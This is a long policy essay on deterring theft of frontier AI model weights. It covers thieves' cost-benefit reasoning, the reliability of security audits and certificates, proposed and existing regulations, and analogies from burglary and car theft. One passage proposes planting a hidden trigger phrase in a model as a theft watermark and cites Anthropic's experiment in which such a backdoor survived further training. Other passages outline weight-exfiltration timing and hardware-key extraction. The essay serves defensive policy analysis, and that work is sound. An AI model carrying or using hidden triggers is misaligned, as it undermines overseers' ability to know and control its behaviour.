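Nevo is right about the harm, but R depends on how long the thief has the stolen model before a free one can do the same harm. After that, the stolen copy is no more dangerous than a download. For a model already on sale, "years" now looks too long, given the measured lags. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. By then, stealing the weights would not even save the thief the cost of a data centre.

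Stolen weights can be valuable to an attacker in the months before other models catch up with the best closed ones. AISI describes this lag as a window in which defenders with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everybody else gets similar abilities. A thief with a stolen copy can exploit those weaknesses before they are fixed.

Slow theft is also less attractive because weights lose value over time. With the checks on outgoing data described earlier, copying a two-terabyte model through its answers would take at least 400 days. By any of these measurements, open-weight models would match a model already on sale well before the thief finished copying it.

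### Models that nobody can buy

A lab's unreleased models are worth more to a thief than its public ones. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that both labs have internal models far more powerful than those they have released. Her sources described rapid advances in mathematics, cybersecurity and AI research. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic presented that month. The measured lags don't reflect these models because they compare open models only with closed models that the public can use.

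Banerjee thinks an unreleased model is worth stealing mainly if it speeds up AI research. He imagines one that makes that research five times as fast, which a country that was behind could use to overtake the leader.

Suppose a government that spends $500 million a month on AI research could steal either of two Calder models. All the values are invented, though the three-month lag is close to Raschka's figure. The first model went on sale today and is worth $50 million a month more to the government than the best open-weight model. The second is an internal model that makes researchers five times as fast at everything except waiting for experiments, which are limited by how many chips they have. If they spend half their time waiting, research as a whole becomes only 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/5)). The extra research would otherwise cost the government about $333 million a month.

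Calder keeps the second model to itself for nine months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another three months to match it. The thief needs a month to steal and install either model. As in the earlier examples, an operation costs $70 million, including the expected penalty.

| | Model on sale | Internal model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra value per month | $50 million | $333 million |
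| Months until a free model matches it | 3 | 12 |
| Months of use for the thief | 2 | 11 |
| Net reward (R) | $100 million | $3.7 billion |
| Worth trying at a 30% chance of success (R above $233 million)? | No | Yes |
| Worth trying at a 5% chance (R above $1.4 billion)? | No | Yes |

The security rule that cuts the chance of success from 30 to 5 per cent doesn't change the government's decision in either column. With or without it, the government would try to steal the second model but not the first. If the lag were ten months, as on the private tests, the first model would be worth $450 million and the rule would deter the theft. To deter theft of the second, the rule would also have to make operations more expensive. If each operation cost $200 million and the penalty stayed the same, theft would be worthwhile only if R exceeded $4.4 billion, so the government wouldn't try.

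The result depends heavily on how much of the government's research the model can speed up. If experiments caused no delays and all of the government's research went five times as fast, R would be $22 billion, and none of these measures would be enough. A government with few chips would gain much less, because its researchers would spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

An internal model has some disadvantages for a thief. Outsiders may not know that it exists or how good it is, although a lab that announces a famous proof gives them a strong hint. It also answers far fewer questions than a public model, so stolen data is harder to hide in its traffic. But there are also fewer other ways to get similar capability. Resellers can't offer access to the model and rival companies can't distil it, so open-weight models may take longer to catch up.

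According to Mills, people at both labs are debating whether to stop releasing their strongest models. If they did, a thief's advantage from stealing one of those models would no longer end with its release. A security rule that applied only at release would then never cover the models most worth stealing.

### Publishing the weights on principle

Someone who believes that everyone should have access to powerful AI might steal a model to publish it. Banerjee considers this very unlikely unless hacking becomes so easy that small groups can steal from a frontier lab. He doesn't expect a state to publish a stolen model either, because that would reveal the state's theft.

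A thief who wants to publish the weights needs no chips and no buyer, so most of the reasons for a small R don't apply. The satisfaction of publishing is also hard to compare with $70 million. A small group couldn't pay for an operation of that size however much it cared, but an employee who already had access might steal the weights for almost no money, with prison as the main risk. Good open-weight models probably weaken this motive, because the public already has something nearly as capable, but it would grow if a lab kept a far stronger model to itself.

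### Making a stolen copy less useful

Most of the defences discussed so far make theft harder. Labs and governments could also make stolen weights less useful, much as a kill switch does with a stolen phone.

One way to make stolen weights less useful is to encrypt them so that only approved machines can run them. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which the company OPAQUE released in September 2026 for labs that hand their models to customers. When a machine wants to run the model, its chips produce a signed report identifying themselves and the software they are running. A key server checks the report against conditions set by the model's builder. If the report meets them, the server sends a decryption key sealed so that only the approved software on that machine can use it. A thief who copied the encrypted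 file from a disk would be unable to read the weights without the key.

This is a preview for developers. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so passing its 91 tests confirms only that the code's logic works. A more basic weakness is that if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from an approved chip, as the TEE.fail attack makes possible, the server can't distinguish the attacker's reports from real ones.

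*AI Security Priorities* calls for stronger hardware. The experts it surveyed ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Nobody has yet built such a module for a frontier model.

*The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) goes further by proposing to build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The paper estimates that a thief would need $500,000 to $2 million of equipment and three to six months to extract the weights, compared with less than an hour and no special equipment for an ordinary graphics chip. A state could easily afford the equipment, but three to six months is about as long as the lead the stolen model would give. A thief might find a faster way, because the paper acknowledges that fixed weights leave repeatable patterns in the chip's power use. The larger problem for the lab is that the chip would take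 years to design and manufacture, so the model in it would be outdated by the time it arrived.

The United States already restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, though enforcement is patchy. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's policy positions, quotes the company's call for a crackdown on "rampant smuggling and workarounds". A few dozen smuggled chips are enough for misuse, so the restrictions mainly affect a government that wants to run thousands of copies of a model or large experiments.

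Chip limits can also raise R for that government. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a few copies of one, so a country short of chips may be unable to train its own and have more to gain from stealing one. Whether the limits make theft more or less attractive overall therefore depends on what other models the country can get. It can currently get good open-weight models, many of them Chinese, so the increase in R is small.

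A lab could also make a stolen model easier to recognise, for example by training it to give a hidden response to a secret phrase. Banerjee only proposed this, but Anthropic's experiment with models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year suggests that a hidden response can survive further training. The phrase could help catch thieves who sell access to the model and expose a state that let its companies use it.

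### Whether better security makes the prize bigger

*Hot Take*, a short forum post, argues that securing AI labs could make things worse. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, so few would invest. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a vastly superior AI could dominate the rest, so everyone would have a strong reason to race for it. Each improvement in security moves the world closer to that race. More investment would produce better models, which would increase R.

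The post notes that states can probably already steal from the leading labs, which by its reasoning should make investors reluctant to fund them, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. This is probably because investors expect to make money from customers, and a state that secretly uses a stolen copy takes away very few of them. The labs' security is still modest, but Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue above $65 billion a year. If weak security has discouraged so little investment, stronger security probably won't attract much more.

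The increase would also have to be very large to cancel the deterrent effect. In the Calder example, extra investment would have to make the weights six times as valuable to thieves before stealing them was as tempting as it had been without the rule.

The argument is more convincing for governments than for private investors. A government that wants a military lead loses much of it if a rival steals the model, so secure labs might persuade it to spend more. But the post deliberately leaves out misuse, and its author accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about that. Security work can also slow the growth in what a thief could gain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed a recent model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, to allow for more security.

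## What a certificate tells a thief

Anthropic's statement that it delayed a model to improve security might discourage a thief who believed it, but outsiders can't check what the company did with the time. A certificate from an independent assessor could be more convincing, especially if a badly guarded lab would find it hard to get one.

### How often an audit can be wrong

Suppose a thief thinks that half of all frontier labs are well guarded and half are badly guarded, and that an operation would have a 5 per cent chance of success against a well-guarded lab and a 30 per cent chance against a badly guarded one. If the thief knows nothing else about Calder AI, it estimates its chance of success there at 17.5 per cent. Calder then gets a certificate. The thief assumes that 90 per cent of well-guarded labs can pass the audit, but it has to guess what share of badly guarded labs can. As before,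 the weights are worth $800 million to the thief and an operation costs $70 million, including the expected penalty, so the theft is worth trying if the chance of success is above 8.75 per cent.

| Badly guarded labs that pass | Certified labs that are well guarded | Thief's estimate of success at Calder | Expected result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90% | 7.5% | −$10 million |
| 30% | 75% | 11.25% | +$20 million |
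| 90% | 50% | 17.5% | +$70 million |

The certificate deters this thief only if fewer than about 16 per cent of badly guarded labs can pass. In the bottom row, well-guarded and badly guarded labs pass equally often, so the thief learns nothing from the certificate.

A lab with poor security can hold a certificate for several reasons. The standard may ask for too little. The assessor may depend on the lab for future work, or may read the lab's documents without testing its systems. And a lab that deserved its certificate in March may have opened a poorly protected data centre by June.

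### Seals that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from organisations that vouched for their conduct. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites and recorded which ones sent junk mail or offered spyware. Edelman disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Of the 924 sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. The difference remained when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail such a test.

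Edelman blamed lax checking. TRUSTe charged the sites it certified, relied largely on what they said about their own practices, and had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. The certificate was therefore easy to get, and it was worth most to sites that customers would otherwise have distrusted, a problem economists call adverse selection.

Responding to an early version of Edelman's study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. The seal covered privacy policies and had no rule against junk mail or spyware, so Edelman was partly testing for things TRUSTe had never promised. He answered that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A lab could exploit the same confusion by advertising a certificate that covered its office computers but not the servers holding its weights. A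 professional thief would notice the omission even if customers did not.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Its issuer evaluated applicants in detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although the sample is small enough that the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. The checks were slow, a backlog built up, and the issuer eventually closed the programme to new applicants. Slow checks would matter less for frontier AI, which has only a handful of labs to assess. Requiring certification by law would end adverse selection, because every lab would have to apply, but it would not make assessors more careful.

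### Card thefts at certified companies

The payment-card industry requires businesses that handle cards to meet a security standard called PCI DSS, and a shop that doesn't can lose its account with the bank. The largest businesses need an on-site audit. Most others fill in a questionnaire and pay an approved company to scan their systems over the internet every quarter.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate flaws and hired six scanning services, which charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. Some issued the certificate even after noticing that the shop's database was open to the internet, which means automatic failure under the scheme's guidelines. Six of the 35 flaws, such as storing card numbers unencrypted, could not be detected from outside.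 The researchers also scanned 1,203 real shops with their own tool and found that 86 per cent had violations that should have disqualified them.

On-site audits have also missed serious problems. In late 2013 thieves stole the financial and personal information of up to 110 million customers of the American retailer Target, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's finance chief testified that the company had held a certificate of compliance as recently as that September, Digital Transactions reported. The Star Tribune's *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014) reported that the assessor, Trustwave, had also passed at least six other companies that thieves later robbed. One was the payment processor Heartland, where the theft of nearly 130 million records began about two months after its clean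 review. Heartland's chief executive said the assessors had overlooked an entire data centre, but doubted that a correct assessment would have prevented the theft.

These cases don't show how often certificates are wrong, because the newspaper went looking for failures. Trustwave had done thousands of audits, most with no known breach afterwards.

Verizon, which sells compliance assessments itself, investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none was at a company fully compliant at the time, according to its *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017). This may be because compliance works extremely well, or because investigators look harder after a theft than assessors do before one. Target expected the card companies to find it non-compliant despite its certificate, because breached companies are almost always found non-compliant.

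Companies also let their security lapse. Verizon (2015) reported that only 29 per cent of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. In Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020), 27.9 per cent of organisations had stayed fully compliant. Missing one requirement out of dozens may not give a thief a way in, but such lapses make a certificate less informative as it ages. An AI lab changes its systems faster than a shop does, so a yearly audit would probably go out of date sooner.

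The payment card scheme provides little evidence about whether certification deters theft, because thieves could rarely see who had a certificate. Visa and MasterCard kept the lists of certified merchants secret, and the only public list was of companies that process payments for others.

### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

A former Trustwave assessor told the Star Tribune that he did about one assessment a week and that bonuses rewarded speed. An employee with a salary of $100,000 could earn $30,000 to $50,000 more by producing as many reports as possible. Trustwave declined to comment.

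An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much such incentives matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors found 7 per cent of plants over the limit for particulate matter, while independent checks found 59 per cent. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some of the tests.

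The researchers and the state's regulator then chose 233 of 473 plants at random for a new system. The regulator randomly assigned each plant an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year accurate auditors earned a bonus. False passes fell by 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from better auditors. The plants also cut their pollution by 28 per cent.

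Under the old system, at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the particulate limit passed their audits. If lab audits were that bad, Calder's certificate would lower the thief's estimate only from 17.5 to about 17.4 per cent. If reforms like India's then cut false passes by 80 per cent, the estimate would fall to about 9 per cent, still slightly too high to deter this thief. Pollution readings are only a rough guide to security audits, but they suggest that changing how assessors are paid would make a very large difference, though it might not be enough to deter the thief.

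The same reforms would be harder to apply to AI labs. Few firms can imitate a capable intelligence agency, so a regulator picking one at random might have only two or three to choose from. A repeat test would also have to be thorough, because a second team that fails to break in may be less skilled than a real thief.

### What other security regimes needed

An audit does little if nobody acts on it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines what a security rule needs besides audits. It compares seven American regimes (its own list has eight), including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the electricity grid, health records and payment cards. It also reviews earlier research and draws on 17 interviews with people in government, AI and cybersecurity.

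Research has found that a security regime needs an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise, as well as clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them and a way to enforce them. Where one of these four was weak, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more common.

The overseer of health records has too few staff. The rules cover more than a million organisations, but between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, at one point to just 60. For chemical plants, the weakness was in the requirements, because the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary until Congress passed a law in 2005, and some companies had not fully followed them.

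The clearest evidence concerns verification. The Pentagon used to accept contractors' word that they met its cybersecurity rules. Auditors who checked a sample in 2019 found companies without basic protections such as multifactor login. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contractors. The health department found similar problems when it began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

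This evidence concerns whether companies adopted security measures and does not show that thieves succeeded less often. Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes produced the best security because little information about the companies' security performance is public.

The researchers then designed three possible regimes for AI and compared them with voluntary cooperation between labs and government. The ratings in this comparison are their own judgments.

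| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Keeps industry's burden low | What it would make public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government standards required by law | High | High | Low | A yearly report without labs' names, and a list of labs that fail to comply |
| Authorisation to supply the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium | No public list in the proposal, but alerts to agencies about labs with problems |
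| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | High | A register of certified models, and labs that fail to comply |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low | High | Whatever each lab chooses |

The legal regime would apply its strictest rules to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Government inspectors would visit the labs, and hackers from the National Security Agency or the cybersecurity agency CISA could test the labs' defences. A lab that didn't fix its problems could face fines or have to stop training. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and rise by perhaps $5 million for each day the violation continued, though a cap of around 2 per cent of yearly revenue would protect smaller labs.

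This design avoids assessors who need the lab's business, whereas the federal authorisation scheme would let each developer choose its own assessor from an approved list. That scheme also requires SL5 for its highest tier, which RAND thought no lab could reach in 2024. A government in a hurry to use a new model would be tempted to waive that requirement or accept a generous assessment.

The legal regime would probably also deter thieves best, but its high security rating depends on inspectors being as good as the proposal assumes. Low government pay may make it hard to hire people who understand a frontier lab's systems, and Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that officials may lack the expertise to keep the requirements up to date.

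### The rules that exist

The main rules in Europe and the United States mostly require a lab to describe its own security. None of them gives a lab a certificate like Calder's.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of a lab | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Decide which attackers to defend against, and protect the weights accordingly | In some cases, a summary without sensitive details |
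| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Write, publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | The plan, with some parts removed |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| US rule on AI diffusion | Rescinded in May 2025 | Get a licence to export the most advanced closed weights, and secure data centres abroad | The required measures, but not licence applications |
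| Company policies | Voluntary | Whatever the company decides | Whatever the company publishes |

The EU's code is the most detailed of those in use. A lab that signs it must set a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The lab must also consider "other expected threat actors", which leaves it some room to decide whether to plan for foreign governments. The code lists measures such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption of stored copies and strict limits on who can reach them. Labs send their full plans to the EU's AI Office and report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. The public sees at most a summary, so a thief can learn what the code requires but not whether an assessor has confirmed that a particular lab does it.

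SB 53 makes more of the lab's own plan public. A large developer may remove details to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false statements about whether it follows the plan. That gives a thief some reason to believe the published plan, though the maximum fine is only $1 million per violation. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, so a lab could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

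California's SB 53 would not reveal most thefts. Developers have to report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A lack of publicly reported thefts would therefore be poor evidence that a lab's security had worked. The RAISE Act follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident rather than 15 days.

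The diffusion rule came closest to making security a condition of permission. The Commerce Department issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required companies to meet demanding security standards at data centres abroad before they could install large numbers of advanced American chips or store the most advanced closed weights there. Two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The rule was mainly about exports, so it would have done less to protect copies of weights that stayed in the United States.

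American proposals since then have varied. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI it buys, possibly as an extension of its existing scheme for contractors. This resembles RAND's second regime. A Senate bill introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for testing before release. The department could ask for the weights themselves, which would create another copy that needs protection.

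### A standard that changed a week before the test

A company policy is easier to change than a law. Anthropic's policy, for example, promised stronger protection, called ASL-3, once its models reached a certain level of risk. On 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. On 22 May it announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4.

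Anthropic called the change minor and argued that weight theft was not the main source of the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. A critic replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exception covered, and that it might cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a lab that can't stop its own staff may not be able to stop outsiders either. The timing also raised suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the original standard, although it might have met it with temporary measures.

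If a lab can relax its security standard in the week before the standard applies, meeting it gives a thief only weak evidence that the lab is secure. This is true even if the change was reasonable, as Anthropic's may have been. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that Anthropic applied the standard as a precaution, before it was sure that the model needed it. Anthropic also published the change, which is how critics found it, and a lab may well understand a risk better as it gets closer.

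Thieves could also learn from the revised wording which employees to recruit. The harm was probably small, because most could have guessed that staff who work directly with the weights are the best people to bribe. A regulator's rule would also need exceptions, but the lab it covered could not add one itself the week before it had to comply.

### Whether publicity helps attackers

Cryptographers and soldiers have traditionally disagreed about secrecy. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Shostack explains this principle in *Friday Star Wars* as meaning that security must not depend on the secrecy of anything that is hard to change. A lab can change a password in a minute, but rebuilding a data centre's network may take a year, so the network should withstand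 a thief who has seen its plans.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to design systems as if thieves knew how they work, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish the plans. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire concluded that publication tends to help attackers in a military setting, where commanders can tell their own side about a weakness and order repairs. It does more for defenders when a system has many users, there is no way to alert only the friendly ones, and nobody can make them all fix the weakness.

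Swire's argument also depends on how easily attackers can learn about a system for themselves. Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* summarises this by saying that secrecy helps little when a system is easy to probe, and more when probing is difficult, impossible or pointless. Anyone can test a popular program at home thousands of times, but a thief who wants to know how Calder's weight servers work has to break in or recruit someone, and each attempt could alert the lab.

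A frontier lab is closer to the military case on both counts. A regulator can warn a handful of labs privately, and most of their defences are hard to probe, so publishing technical details would do little for security. Deterrence doesn't require those details either, because thieves need to know only that the theft would probably fail.

A regulator can safely publish the outcome it requires, such as stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, because thieves learn what level of defense to expect but little about how to get around it. Publishing the requirement does reveal which attackers the rule isn't designed to stop, and a government that reads that labs need only reach SL3 could take it as encouragement. But that government would learn little new, since the press has already reported that two labs are at or just below that level.

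Publishing information about controls takes more care. A limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve every transfer both still work if thieves know about them. But a thief would benefit from knowing the names of those two people, the software version on the servers, or the amount of traffic that sets off an alarm. Calder could publish that it has these controls and give such details only to its assessors.

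To judge an audit result, thieves need to know who did the audit, when, what it covered and how hard the testers tried. "Certified secure" is less convincing than a statement that a government team spent six weeks trying to copy the weights and failed. The full report should stay secret because it lists the weaknesses the team found. A regulator that collected such reports from every lab would become a valuable target. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence of data theft but warned the plants that it was possible.

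### Naming a lab that failed

A public failure punishes the lab, which may lose customers, and gives its competitors a reason to keep up their own security. It also shows thieves which lab is easier to rob. In the example at the start of this section, a thief who trusted the audits put its chance of success at a certified lab at 7.5 per cent. At that chance, the thief would lose $17.5 million on average by robbing Marlow, the domestic competitor whose model is worth $700 million to it. If the regulator announces that Marlow has failed, the thief's estimate rises to 30 per cent and it can expect to make $140 million.

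Leaving out the name gives only limited protection, because there are so few labs. If a yearly report revealed that one of four labs had failed, and the thief assumed the other three were well guarded, its average estimate would be 11.25 per cent. That would make robbing Calder profitable again, by $20 million, even if Calder had passed. Anonymous reports work better in health care, where a thief learns almost nothing from one failure among a million organisations.

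American electricity regulators have dealt with this problem. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, the body that sets the grid's security standards, first recommended naming companies that broke the rules. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020), they reversed themselves in September 2020 because they had decided that disclosure created "substantial risks" to the grid's security. They would now keep each filing entirely confidential.

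Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen disagreed. He told Utility Dive that neither Duke Energy nor Pacific Gas & Electric had a reported spike in cyberattacks after news reports identified them as violators in 2019. This is weak evidence against the regulators' fears, because it covers only two companies, attacks on utilities often stay secret, and a foreign agency that used the news to choose a target would have had good reason to hide it.

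Regulators could avoid helping thieves by delaying the announcement of a failed audit. The American health department's "wall of shame" lists organisations that have lost the records of more than 500 people. It names them after the damage is done, whereas an audit failure identifies a weakness that thieves can still use. A regulator could fine a lab or halt its training at once, and name it only after a second test showed that it had fixed the problem. The delayed announcement would still embarrass the lab.

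A public register of certificates makes it harder to hide a lab's failure, because a thief can infer one when a name disappears. The regulator could leave a lab on the register while it makes repairs, though this would make the register less accurate. If certificates last two years, one lab in five fails in that time and each gets 30 days to fix the problem, then fewer than 1 per cent of the labs on the register would have a known failure at any moment. That would barely change a thief's estimate of a listed lab's security. If repairs took a year, the figure would be 10 per cent, and thieves would have good reason to stop trusting the register.

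## What security mandates did to other kinds of theft

No government yet requires frontier labs to hold a security certificate, so nobody can compare attempted thefts before and after such a rule. But governments have required stronger windows, cars that are harder to start without the key, and phones that owners can disable remotely, and the payment industry has pushed banks and shops to use chip cards. Some of these changes created natural experiments, in which a rule protected some targets and left similar ones unprotected for reasons that had little to do with how much thieves wanted them.

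### Burglar-resistant windows in Dutch homes

Since January 1999, Dutch builders have needed certified burglar-resistant locks, windows and doors to get a permit for a new home. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, compared homes completed between 2001 and 2005, nearly all of which met the rule, with homes completed between 1993 and 2000. They used a national survey in which almost 9,800 residents of these homes reported any burglaries in the previous two years.

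Burglars stole from 2.15 per cent of the older homes and 1.61 per cent of the newer ones. After adjusting for differences between the households, buildings and neighbourhoods, the researchers found that the rule had reduced burglary by 26 per cent.

Most of that reduction seems to have come from burglars failing rather than staying away. When the researchers also counted failed attempts, the figures were 4.32 per cent for older homes and 4.12 per cent for newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roughly half of the burglaries in older homes succeeded, compared with 39 per cent in newer ones. In the decision model, the rule lowered the real success probability, p, but many burglars either didn't know this or thought 39 per cent was good enough. Vollaard and van Ours suspected that the stronger windows were not obvious to all burglars. However, the survey was too small to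 rule out deterrence, since the true fall in completed and attempted burglaries together could have been as large as a quarter.

The researchers also looked for displacement. If burglars were moving to older homes, those homes should have been burgled more in areas with many new ones, but data from 57,000 households showed no clear sign of this. Bicycle theft and theft from cars did not rise significantly around the protected homes either. These tests were not very precise. The estimated increase in each crime was about as large as the yearly fall in burglary, although both increases could be due to chance. Burglars who kept trying the new homes also had less reason to go elsewhere.

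Some of the homes had a voluntary certificate called Secured by Design, which required more than the law did, including secure garage doors and a clear view of parking areas. The study found no sign that these homes were burgled less than others, perhaps because developers wanted the certificate most where burglary was a problem.

### Cars that thieves could not hot-wire

An electronic engine immobiliser blocks a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition, so a thief cannot start the engine by joining wires. The European Union required one in every new car from October 1998. Manufacturers prepared early, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

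Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used Dutch records of car thefts from 1995 to 2008. They compared theft rates within 24 models sold both with and without a standard immobiliser, allowing for the age of the car. Each year, thieves took 3.9 of every 1,000 cars without an immobiliser and 1.9 of every 1,000 with one. The statistical estimate gives almost the same gap. The paper reports it as 72 per cent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a 51 per cent reduction.

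Part of the gap arose because thieves turned to older cars. Dutch number plates show roughly how old a car is, so a thief could guess which cars had no immobiliser. Once protected versions of a model were on sale, the risk to unprotected ones rose by about 30 per cent, though this estimate is rough. *The engine immobiliser* (2016), the published version of the study, concludes that the device reduced car theft by 40 per cent after allowing for displacement. An immobiliser cost €50 per car, and fitting 34 cars prevented one theft, so each prevented theft cost about €1,700.

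The immobiliser did much less for expensive cars. Theft of small city cars fell by about half. Executive cars had been stolen about four times as often, and their theft fell by only 15 per cent, which could be chance. A joyrider who wants a lift home gains little from the theft (a very small R) and gives up when hot-wiring stops working. Professionals who could sell a €50,000 car found other ways to take it. Some stole keys from restaurants, changing rooms and owners' homes, and others hauled cars away on flatbed trucks. The immobiliser therefore raised the attack cost, c, as well as lowering p, but these thieves still found the theft worthwhile. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics and start it without the key.

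Some evidence also suggests that failed attempts eventually deterred car thieves. Farrell and Brown (2015) point out that attempted car theft fell later than completed theft, as it would if thieves tried a few more times before they quit. In the United States, manufacturers had incentives to protect the models at highest risk. *The great American car crime decline* (Farrell, 2025) found that theft of vehicles with immobilisers there fell 80 per cent relative to a matched group. National theft rates took decades to fall by a similar amount, partly because old cars stayed on the road and thieves kept finding ways around each improvement.

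### A tracker that thieves could not see

LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can find the car after a theft. Nothing on the outside shows which cars have one. LoJack leaves p unchanged, because a thief can drive the car away as easily as before, but it raises the expected penalty, F, by leading police to the thief or the workshop. It also lowers R, because the thief may lose the car before selling it.

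LoJack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt compared cities that had LoJack with cities that did not yet have it. They found that car theft fell sharply where it was available, while other crime hardly changed. A general fall in crime is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result also suggests that car thieves did not simply switch to burglary. According to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston after LoJack arrived, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles, though other causes may have contributed.

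These are large falls for a device that only about 2 per cent of cars had after five years. One explanation is that professional thieves steal many cars. A workshop that dismantles 100 stolen cars a year has an 87 per cent chance of receiving at least one with a tracker (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and one may be enough to bring the police. All car owners in the area benefit, and LoJack buyers get less than a tenth of the total benefit. Too few people buy it, as Shavell's theory of hidden precautions predicts.

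The opposite happened in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars to avoid because Ford had exclusive rights to LoJack and advertised which of its models carried it. Vollaard and van Ours describe a study by Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, who found that theft of those models fell but theft of unprotected cars rose.

### Phones that stop working

A kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone lock it and erase its data remotely. The phone is as easy to steal as before, but the switch lowers R because a locked phone is worth much less to the thief. Hardware-locked weights would have a similar effect on AI theft.

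Apple introduced an anti-theft feature called Activation Lock in September 2013. California then passed a law requiring anti-theft features in new phones from July 2015. *Smartphone thieves, meet California's kill switch* (Kopytoff, 2014) explains that these features had to be on by default. The default matters because a thief can't see whether an owner has turned the feature on, and will probably steal the phone anyway if most owners haven't.

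The evidence is much weaker for kill switches than for immobilisers, because most of it is officials' before-and-after figures. SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* reports that iPhone thefts fell by 25 per cent in New York and 40 per cent in San Francisco between January 2013 and December 2014, and that monthly phone thefts in London had halved since September 2013. These declines came before California's law took effect, so at most they show that the feature worked, not that the mandate did.

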